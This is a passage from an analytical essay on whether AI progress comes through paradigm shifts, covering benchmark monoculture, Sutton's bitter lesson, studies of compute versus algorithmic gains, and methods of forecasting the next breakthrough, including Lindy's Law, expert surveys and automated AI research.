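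Kuhn's paradigm shifts happen within a community, so two or three revolutions in different communities do not form a succession. The popular sequence consists of one episode from each community, arranged by date as if a single group of people had lived through them all. But chess programmers never had an expert-system period, and image-recognition researchers never had a period of large-scale search.

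Koch and Peterson suggest a looser test, in which small, steady gains on a benchmark are normal science and large jumps are a sign of major innovation. AlexNet would easily pass. However, a jump is meaningful only if the score measures the same thing before and after, so a benchmark can record a better method but not a change in the questions researchers ask.

### Rival schools, then a monoculture

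Koch and Peterson's account allows for only one paradigm. They argue that until the late 1980s, AI had competing schools that could not agree on what intelligence was or what a good theory of it would look like. McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited parts working together. The two men began as close colleagues at MIT, but McCarthy left to found a rival group at Stanford. "We tend to have these separate empires," he said.

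Nobody forced the schools to settle their differences, because their main funder, ARPA (later DARPA), gave money to people it trusted and asked for little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers in the 1980s relied partly on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grant holders presented their results.

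The contests replaced this with a score. For about twenty years afterwards, several families of methods did roughly equally well. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people could inspect, were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines later in the decade, and more elaborate Bayesian models in the 2000s. Accuracy mattered most, but researchers still valued other qualities. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have since largely replaced these graphs.

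The study draws on archives, 45 interviews and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The interviewees included DARPA managers who started the contests, engineers who built statistical speech recognisers, and critics of deep learning. Koch and Peterson searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI, then used a statistical method to estimate how fast researchers were publishing on each and when the rate changed. Publication on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won. Publication on the other approaches stayed level, so their share of the growing field fell.

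Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. They trace it to incentives. Researchers needed record scores to publish, and the safest way to get them was to adjust the model that held the current record. Companies had the data and computers to build larger networks, which reliably scored better. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history up to 2021, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which deep learning was best at, and deep learning was so hard to interpret that researchers had trouble judging it in any other way.

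This account explains the expert-system, speech and vision cases better than a succession of paradigms does. If it is right, deep learning was AI's first paradigm, and its rise was what Kuhn called a field maturing. Chess fits less well, because chess programmers had an undisputed score, the result of a game, decades before DARPA's contests, yet they ended up with engines that combine search and learned evaluation. A shared score may therefore be necessary for a monoculture but not sufficient.

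The evidence also has gaps. None of the 14 conferences specialises in speech, robotics or automated reasoning, so the counts would miss most of the people who developed proof checkers such as Lean. The papers stop in 2018, before GPT-3. Diffusion models replaced GANs entirely inside the monoculture, and the account gives no way to distinguish this from ordinary progress, which it may have been.

The shared standard has also weakened. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks drove the field forward, but finds the scientific case for them much less clear than the ethical case against them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the most prominent benchmarks now work more as marketing than as measurement. Many were designed with little attention to whether they measure what their names promise. They are supposed to test general knowledge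 or reasoning, but mostly contain questions on science and engineering, especially mathematics. If developers can choose which scores to advertise, a benchmark no longer settles arguments as the word error rate did in 1988.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gave a simpler explanation of which methods win. He argued that general methods that can use more computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the task.

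His argument depends on the length of a research project. Over a few years, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method outperforms the carefully built program. The lesson is bitter because researchers like programs that work the way they believe their own minds work.

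Sutton's four examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Go supports his argument best, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed the versions that had learned from human games. Vision supports it nearly as well. In speech, he describes statistical methods beating human knowledge in a DARPA competition of the 1970s. But Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets then, relied heavily on hand-written knowledge, and statistical methods did not decisively beat rules until 1988. Chess is the weakest example. Sutton credits the 1997 win to "massive, deep search", but before that match Deep Blue's designers had worked more on its chess knowledge than on its speed. Today's engines, which learned their evaluation from data, are a better example.

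The cases he left out are mixed. Watson's progress slowed as its engineers wrote more and more specialised components, as he would expect. Diffusion models were easier than GANs to train at a large scale, but they did not beat GANs by using less human knowledge, since both learn from pictures. XCON needed product facts that more computing power could not have supplied, such as which cable a new disk drive required.

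Sutton himself is unsure where language models belong. When Patel raised the subject in *Richard Sutton* in 2025, Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a losing approach based on human knowledge. He accepted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but said that in practice people become attached to the human knowledge and lose to those who never relied on it.

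### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, in which he argued that human design had moved to a different place. People build into a convolutional network the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and they also choose the network's structure, its training method and what goes in the labels. Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under different lighting. Training on many more labelled pictures could fix this, but Brooks saw that as another way of building in human knowledge.

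Data labelling supports him, because ImageNet's categories and HealthBench's grading criteria both took a great deal of human judgement. Later results give less support to his point about convolution. He expected that a network that had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Vision transformers have much less of this knowledge built in, and by 2023 they performed about as well as convolutional networks with similar compute.

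Human effort is still needed, but some of it now applies to more kinds of work. Digital's rules were useful for configuring Digital's computers, whereas developers have used the transformer for text, pictures, video and proofs. Labels and grading criteria are more like Digital's rules, because people have to write new ones for each new kind of work.

Brooks also warned that chips were improving more slowly, which would make ever-larger networks impractical. Developers got round this by spending more. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, while the compute in the largest training runs has grown about four times a year over the last decade. Over ten years, those rates give a 58-fold and a millionfold increase. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute at about five times a year. Much of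 the last decade's additional compute became available because companies decided to pay for it, whereas Sutton wrote that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available".

### How much comes from scale?

Several recent studies have tried to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses a statistical model to estimate how a language model's score depends on its training compute, release date and developer. It estimates that a language model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the training compute and about 83% with a hundred times.

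Compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Between the earliest and latest periods, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, while improvements in method shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. The earlier top model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, and compute growing fivefold a year would rise only 25-fold in two years.

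Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Across all 809 models, differences in compute accounted for only about a third of the variation in score. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. That is close to the estimate of sixfold a year for algorithmic gains that *From AGI to ASI* cites. Better methods therefore greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score, while the record scores came from using more compute. Because all 809 systems were large language models, the study can't be used to determine why language models outperformed earlier approaches.

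An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from recurrent networks, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test still left the total below 100.

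The team then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017. To reach a fairly high prediction error, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a gap of about 350 times. Following DeepMind's advice to train smaller models on more text cut the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

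This is the best quantitative support for Sutton, since the winning method's advantage grew with scale. It also gives some support to the view that AI advances through revolutions, because most of the progress came from one change of design, with years of small refinements around it. But the largest networks in the experiments had about 29 million weights, so the figure of 350 is an extrapolation, and the experiments did not cover better training data or anything developed after 2023.

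*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a rival explanation. Perhaps developers found algorithms that suit large training runs because those were the runs they were doing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found algorithms that worked better in small runs, as some university laboratories try to do now. If so, the record shows which methods work best when companies multiply their spending, and Sutton's lesson is partly a result of that growth in spending.

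### Accumulation

AI may also have advanced by adding new methods and keeping most of the old ones. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta pruning alongside a neural network. The tree search of earlier Go programs became the core of AlphaZero. Developers now use the discriminator from GANs to speed up diffusion models, and they train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which goes back to Samuel's checkers program. Lean checks proofs with the kind of formal logic that McCarthy championed.

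Some older ideas survive in nearly every history, so it is hard to say what would count against this reading. It is more useful if we specify what tends to survive. In the eight cases, general procedures such as search, backpropagation and adversarial training survived, while knowledge that people had written down for one task mostly did not. Researchers dropped alternative pronunciations, hand-designed image measurements, Go features and the hand-tuned evaluation of chess positions. Such knowledge survived where people have to inspect it or deliberately change it, as with tax rules, warnings about drug combinations and Lean's library of theorems.

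A field can therefore replace a method while still building on earlier work. Vision researchers replaced the method that SIFT specialists had worked on, but they kept the contest, the images and the scoring. Whether a change looks like a revolution depends partly on whether the historian focuses on the researchers whose method was replaced or on the components that were kept.

### Is the supply of ideas shrinking?

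If breakthroughs combine older ideas, a field needs a variety of them. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that each success in AI reduces that variety. They analysed about 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each paper, they extracted the ten words that best distinguished its abstract from others, then measured how unequally each year's papers shared these keywords.

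The measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for almost everything. With *n* keywords in order from rarest to commonest, and *x* the number of papers that use each one, it is

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total of x) − (n + 1) / n

Suppose four keywords appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers. The sum in the first brackets is 300, so G = 600/400 − 1.25 = 0.25. If the most common keyword rises to 60 papers and the others stay the same, G is 0.33. The actual G rose by about as much, from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025.

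The coefficient hardly moved for decades before 2017, and AlexNet's win in 2012 did not change that. Koch and Peterson may still be right that a break came in 2013, because neural networks could crowd out their rivals at AI conferences without narrowing the vocabulary of computing as a whole. The later rise is hard to interpret because AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. If AI papers resemble one another more than other computing papers do, that growth alone would raise the coefficient, even if AI had become no narrower.

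Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million researchers. They labelled each one every year as working in AI, systems or theory, according to where most of that person's papers fell, and found 918,862 changes of label. Of these moves, 53.8% ended in AI. This is weak evidence of a rush into AI, because the figure covers the whole period since 1990 and there were only three fields to move between. At most 46.2% of the moves can have been out of AI, so its net gain was at least 7.6% of all moves, or about 70,000. The share also counts moves rather than people, so someone who wrote about both AI and systems could be counted several times.

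To track the life of ideas, the team treated every noun as an idea. A noun counted as in use once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and stopped counting after three years without meeting that condition. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell after each jump. The number of nouns in use also grew towards a ceiling and then fell below it, with a small drop after AlexNet and a steeper one after the transformer. Lu and colleagues see early signs of another drop since the arrival of large language models, though they say they need more years of data to be sure.

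Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were old words when neural-network researchers gave them new meanings, so the count probably missed both, while a new product name would count as an idea if enough papers mentioned it. The curves are weaker evidence than the raw counts. Lu and colleagues chose the start of each wave in advance and fitted a curve with six adjustable numbers to each one. The wave from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly points, and a curve that flexible could fit them almost regardless of their values. The narrowing of vocabulary since 2017 is a firmer finding, and it is consistent with a monoculture that arrived later and covered a wider area than Koch and Peterson's data could show.

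### A history of winners

The evidence for all four readings is skewed toward successes, because people list breakthroughs after they know what worked. Sutton's four examples are all victories for computation. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* restates his argument with AlphaZero, GPT-3 and convolutional networks, which are also victories. Lu and colleagues begin their waves with AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. The eight cases in the table are also famous, though Watson's use in medicine and the collapse of the expert-system market add some failures.

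Such a list can mislead even if every item on it is correct. Suppose 1,000 teams bet on scaling up a general method and 10 succeed, while 100 teams bet on expert knowledge and 2 succeed. Scaling accounts for 10 of the 12 successes, so it looks like the better bet, but a team that relied on expert knowledge was twice as likely to succeed.

Some large investments in computing power did fail. In the 1980s, Japan began a ten-year project, the Fifth Generation, to build supercomputers for AI, and DARPA responded with a programme of about $1 billion. Neither produced the intelligent machines its planners hoped for. Sutton could reply that the Fifth Generation's logic programs were not a method that benefits from scale. But unless we can identify scalable methods without first seeing which ones succeed, the bitter lesson is true by definition.

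Records that include the losers are better evidence. The results of DARPA's contests and ImageNet list scores for losing entries, and Koch and Peterson counted papers on methods that faded. These records are strong evidence that learned methods displaced hand-written ones in speech and vision. But the contests only admitted programs whose output the organisers could score, so their results are a poor guide to work that mainly aimed to explain how people see or speak.

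## Whether the pattern can predict the next breakthrough

People have forecast AI's next change of method by looking at past cycles, how long methods usually last, which data had just become available, and what specialists expected. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and their success often depends on what the forecaster meant by a new method. Anyone who predicted in 2016 that deep learning would soon be replaced has been wrong for ten years, but anyone who predicted that a new kind of neural network would take over language research was right within a few years.

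### Cycles

For MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) analysed the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, from the section's start in 1993 to November 2018. Over that period, words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Hao found a shift to machine learning around 2000, a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s, and more recent growth in reinforcement learning.

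The article also gave each earlier decade its own technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the 2020s should be no different, which would mean the era of deep learning might soon end.

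Nearly seven years into the 2020s, the leading AI systems are still deep neural networks. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A defender of the forecast could count the transformer as the technique of the 2020s, but by that standard any important invention would make the forecast come true.

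Readers could have spotted the weakness in 2019. The data began in 1993, so they could not support the first half of the cycle. Hao's charts for the 1990s and 2000s showed "steady competition" between several methods, which doesn't fit the claim that Bayesian networks dominated one decade and support vector machines the next.

The strength of the pattern also depends on how finely the historian divides the methods. Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple forecast, in which something that has happened on *k* of *n* occasions has a (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) chance of happening next time. Hao's six decades contain five transitions, and the technique changed at all five, so the chance of another change would be 6/7, or 86%. But knowledge-based systems were symbolic, and grouping them with the symbolic methods of the 1970s leaves four changes and a chance of 5/7, or 71%. Also treating Bayesian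 networks and support vector machines as one statistical approach, as Nguyen does, leaves three changes and a chance of 57%.

*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) described a slower cycle in language research. Empiricists, who learn from data, led in the 1950s, and rationalists, who start from rules and structure, led in the 1970s. Church's generation revived empiricism around 1990. For the 2010s, Church listed "A Return to Rationalism?" Church admitted drawing the swings to make a point instead of fitting them to data.

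Church gave a reason for the forecast. Statistical programs of the time relied on counts of short sequences of words, which miss connections between words that are far apart. In "The man who said that the dogs were barking is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", eight words earlier. A program that uses only the previous two words, "were barking", can't determine that the subject is singular. Church thought that researchers had been picking the easy cases and that the next generation would have to tackle the hard ones.

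The next generation did tackle them, but with neural networks. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe the 2010s as a third period of empiricism and call the pendulum an unfortunate metaphor. Church had been right about the problem, which attention later did much to solve, but wrong about who would solve it. Because a pendulum has only two sides, the metaphor could not have been used to predict a third option.

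Church and Liberman still thought it "a good bet that the future will not be like the present". They expected some mixture of logic, probability and neural networks, in different proportions from those of 2021. Language models that use Lean fit that description, but so would many other systems. They also observed that the next dominant approach can always be found in a community that seems marginal at the time. Neural-network researchers were such a community in 2000. But most marginal communities stay marginal, so the observation does little to help a forecaster identify the next dominant approach.

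### DARPA's third wave

In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes. The agency described a first wave of AI based on hand-written rules and a second, from the 1990s, based on statistical learning from large amounts of data. It wanted a third, in which machines would adapt to changing situations and become partners in solving problems. This was both a forecast and a plan, since DARPA could fund the kind of research it predicted, as it had with the speech contests. One scheme gave researchers 18 months to show that a risky idea could work.

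DARPA complained that second-wave systems needed a lot of good training data, did not adapt, came with few guarantees and could not explain their results. According to its *AI Next Campaign*, collecting, labelling and checking the data was "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".

The campaign is now complete, and the agency predicted what the machines would be like better than how they would be developed. In 2026, people use AI as a partner on problems nobody trained it for, but these systems came from pushing second-wave methods much further. Language models avoided most of the labelling by learning to predict raw text, and companies paid for the labelling that remained. Meta's payment for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, was about seven times the announced budget of AI Next.

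Two of the complaints still hold, since neural networks remain hard to explain and offer few guarantees outside fields such as mathematics, where an ordinary program can check the answer. DARPA had identified real weaknesses, but that does not mean a new kind of AI has to remove a weakness before the old kind can succeed.

### Lindy's Law

Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The blogger Scott Alexander applied it to AI in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was responding to a common argument that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. People who make this argument conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. Alexander accepted the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument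 and asked how long one would take.

The rule assumes that we are looking at a method at a random moment in its life. There is then a 25% chance that the method is in the last quarter of its life. If so, at least three-quarters of its life is over, and what remains is at most a third of its present age. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so it has a 25% chance of being surpassed within three years. More generally, a method of age *a* is still unsurpassed after *t* more years with probability

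a / (a + t)

For the transformer, the probability at three years is 9/12, or 75%. It reaches 50% when *t* equals *a*, nine years from now.

Alexander listed the landmarks that led to today's language models. The formula gives very different answers for each:

| Landmark | Approximate age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | 70 years | 23 years | 70 years |
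| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on people's ratings, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Long reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

The rows do not contradict one another, because replacing neural networks would be a much bigger change than replacing one way of training them. But anyone who wants a date for "the next paradigm" must first choose a row, and that choice affects the date far more than the formula does. Alexander compares the landmarks to an evolutionary tree and asks how distant the common ancestor of AGI and language models will be. Yann LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning without language models, which points to the transformer's row. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic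 of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which points to the row above it.

A single forecast of this kind is hard to prove wrong. In 2018, GANs were four years old, so the formula gave even odds of a successor by 2022, and diffusion models overtook them in 2021. In 2020, the transformer was three years old, so the formula gave even odds of a successor by 2023, and none came. One success in two is consistent with a 50% forecast, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts better than a coin toss.

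The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. A method's prominence prompts people to ask when it will end, so they are not asking at a random time in its life. Hidden Markov models and convolutional networks each spent about twenty years in obscurity before they succeeded, and a forecaster has to decide whether to count those years.

Alexander thinks the rule gives an upper limit. New ideas may get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows, and in practice the two effects tend to cancel out. Companies also already have the computers to scale up a new method quickly, whereas scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. The point about computers is stronger, because a successor might still need other software or chips but would not have to wait for somebody to build the first large data centres.

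### Old algorithms and new data

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, proposed a different clue in 2016. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known advances:

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's win at chess | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
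| Google's translation of Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 years | Under a year |
| Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's player of 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | | 18 years | Under 3 years |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms already existed and only lacked data. If so, forecasters should watch for new datasets, and funders should pay for them if they want breakthroughs.

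Six cases is a small sample, and each depends on which earlier work is counted as the ancestor, as with Lindy's Law. For Deep Blue, Wissner-Gross counted from a 1983 refinement of alpha-beta pruning. Counting from alpha-beta itself would roughly triple the lag. The dataset he matched to it was a collection of 700,000 master games, but Deep Blue's designers put most of their late effort into the evaluation function. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation result, so the short lag between dataset and breakthrough may only mean that people collect data when they are ready to use it.

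The list also contains only successes. Many datasets were modeled on ImageNet, but few led to a comparable breakthrough. A fair test would start with all the large datasets published in a given year and count how many led to a breakthrough.

Later events partly supported Wissner-Gross's view. He wrote that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might let machines write long creative works and complete standard exams within a few years. Language models learned to do both from an enormous amount of text. But they used the transformer, which appeared the year after he wrote, and ChatGPT came five years after that, not eighteen. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. The broader idea, that progress comes where a program can get plenty of reliable information, has held up better, and Lean's role in the mathematics of 2026 supports it.

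### Could reviewers spot it?

Perhaps the next breakthrough has already appeared in a paper that specialists have read. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for all submissions, including rejected ones. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) used 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to test whether reviewers gave high scores to "catalysts", papers that changed the direction of later research.

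To measure this, a program followed chains of citations at random and gave each paper two lists of numbers, one describing the work it drew on and the other the work that followed it. The score is 1 minus the similarity of the two lists, so a higher score means that the later work moved further from the earlier work. For example, if the lists were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 as vectors, their similarity would be 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the score would be 0.4. The average score was 0.76.

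Reviewers' scores were almost unrelated to this measure. Accepted papers averaged 0.760 and rejected ones 0.762, and a slightly larger share of rejected papers reached the top tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). Relative to the measure, reviewers overrated papers in fashionable areas such as vision transformers and diffusion, and underrated papers in areas such as quantum machine learning.

The language model GPT-4o-mini did no better when it rated each paper's potential to disrupt the field. When Huang compared a random paper from the most-cited 2% with a random paper from the rest, the model rated the highly cited one higher only 42% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The model was small by 2026 standards and was given only each paper's title and abstract.

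The result is suggestive, but the measure misses some obvious breakthroughs. It put an influential paper on diffusion models at the 26th percentile because the papers that followed stayed close to the work that preceded it. It also counts only citations between ICLR papers, and 71% of the rejected papers never reappeared anywhere else, so the influence they might have had can't be known. Huang does not conclude that peer review has failed, since reviewers look for rigour and immediate value rather than long-term influence.

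Huang's more impressive figures cannot be used for prediction because they depend on what happened after each paper was published. Topics grew about 7.5 times as fast after papers classed as "topic initiators" as after comparable papers, but a paper qualified only if its topic's share at least doubled in the years after it. The citation measure also requires several years of later papers. Lu and colleagues, who measured the narrowing of AI's vocabulary, also say that the next breakthrough cannot yet be predicted.

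### What specialists expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the field's future. According to The Decoder, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic. Fortune (2025) reported the survey alongside LeCun's view that "just scaling up" language models would not reach human level.

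These answers are hard to score because "current approaches" could mean many things. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and tools, in addition to larger models. Respondents could claim to have been right if they meant only bigger text predictors, but not yet if they meant deep learning as a whole. Lean is one good example of the expected role for symbolic methods, but it checks proofs that neural networks write, which is well short of half the work.

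The association's own report, AAAI (2025), includes a chapter on robots and other systems that learn by acting in the world. It describes this approach as a third paradigm beside explicit knowledge and neural networks. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on this theme thought it important for AI's future, but only 31% of the respondents chose to answer them, probably those most interested in the theme.

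The predictions in older surveys can now be checked. Muehlhauser (2016) describes a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. No such computer existed by 1992 or 2022, so the first two groups, more than half of the respondents, were too optimistic, although they worked in or near the field.

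Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerated the early hype. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. John McCarthy was more careful in 1977, saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years. His forecast has not been proved wrong, but only because the range was so wide.

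In November 2026, opinion was still divided on how far current methods could go. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Many of them presumably expected current methods to improve a good deal more, though people can also fear systems much like today's. Three days later, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that scaling was reaching its limits, according to Stanford University's long-running study of AI.

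### World models

Some researchers have committed their careers to one possible successor, the world model, which is a system that learns how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet, runs World Labs. AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) gives their reasons. For LeCun, a world model lets an AI system "predict the consequences of its own actions", which Sutton also thinks an intelligent system should do. Li describes it as learning the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how an object responds to a push.

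The strongest argument comes from robotics. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University points out that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the mug, the movement of the hand and the contact between the two, and that predicting the next word deals with none of these. A robot that could practise in an accurate simulation would need fewer costly trials in the real world.

The evidence for world models so far is mostly that able people and investors believe in them. Louis Castricato abandoned a doctorate on language models because the fundamental research seemed finished, and now builds video-game worlds that respond as a character moves through them. Li herself calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and people use it for robot controllers, games and weather forecasts. World models have not yet produced an equivalent of AlexNet, whose result on a shared test made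 other specialists change methods.

Their advocates' records are mixed. LeCun kept working on convolutional networks while they were out of fashion, and was right. He was also enthusiastic about GANs, which diffusion models soon overtook. Li was right about data when few colleagues agreed. But hundreds of researchers have held unpopular views, and we remember these two partly because some of theirs worked out.

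If world models succeed, historians may still disagree about whether this was a paradigm shift. The systems Li and LeCun describe would probably be deep neural networks that learn mainly from unlabelled data. They could replace language models in robotics while leaving most of the underlying methods in place.

### Forecasting the trend instead of the method

Alexander argues that a forecaster doesn't need to know the next method. He says new paradigms were useful in the past because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more computation. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk a replacement. If improvement stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. He concludes that the best way to forecast AI's abilities is to extend the present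 trend.

Chess supports him. David Levy's 1986 extrapolation from chess machines' ratings missed the date of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov by only three years. The ratings Levy used covered a period in which programmers switched from selective to full search, and the trend continued through the change.

Image recognition is a counterexample. On the images from ImageNet's 2010 contest, the best error rate with hand-designed features fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year. AlexNet then cut it by another 8.7 points, about three and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. Two years of results are a weak basis for a trend, but a longer record of the same methods would not have helped predict AlexNet either.

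For decades, chess had one undisputed score and machines that grew steadily faster, but AI in general has no such score, and a trend on one benchmark ends when models get nearly everything right. Alexander's claim that progress would resume within months is also weaker than the rest of the argument. A company can try the proposals it has, but hidden Markov models and convolutional networks both lay unused for years while people who knew about them preferred other methods. Today's companies have far more money and many more researchers, so the wait could be shorter, but the past gives little reason to expect it to last only a few months.

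Even a perfect trend would help only some people, because it would not show which method will produce the next advance. A government preparing for more capable AI may not care about the method, but a doctoral student choosing a subject or an investor choosing between language models and world models needs to know it.

### AI that does AI research

All these methods assume that people will keep finding new ideas at roughly the historical rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that this would change very soon. All the forecasters in the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. Before the update, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence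 was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Such a change would make Lindy's Law less reliable, because it measures a method's age in years. The amount of research since the method appeared might be a better measure. ICLR received 36,113 submissions between 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 2025. By the same reasoning as before, the transformer would have a 25% chance of being surpassed after a third as many more, or about 12,000 papers. ICLR received 11,663 in 2025, so that would take about one year instead of three. If AI researchers then wrote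 ten times as many papers a year, it would take about five weeks.

Few people would believe the last figure, because papers are a poor measure of new ideas. Many describe small variations on the same model, and AI's vocabulary has been narrowing as the number of papers grows. Automated researchers might narrow it further if companies use them to improve their existing products. But a program has no career invested in an old method, so it might switch methods more readily than the prolific researchers Bao and colleagues studied.

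Other forecasters expect a much slower change. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. In a debate hosted by Patel in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. VentureBeat is enthusiastic about the recent results but notes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

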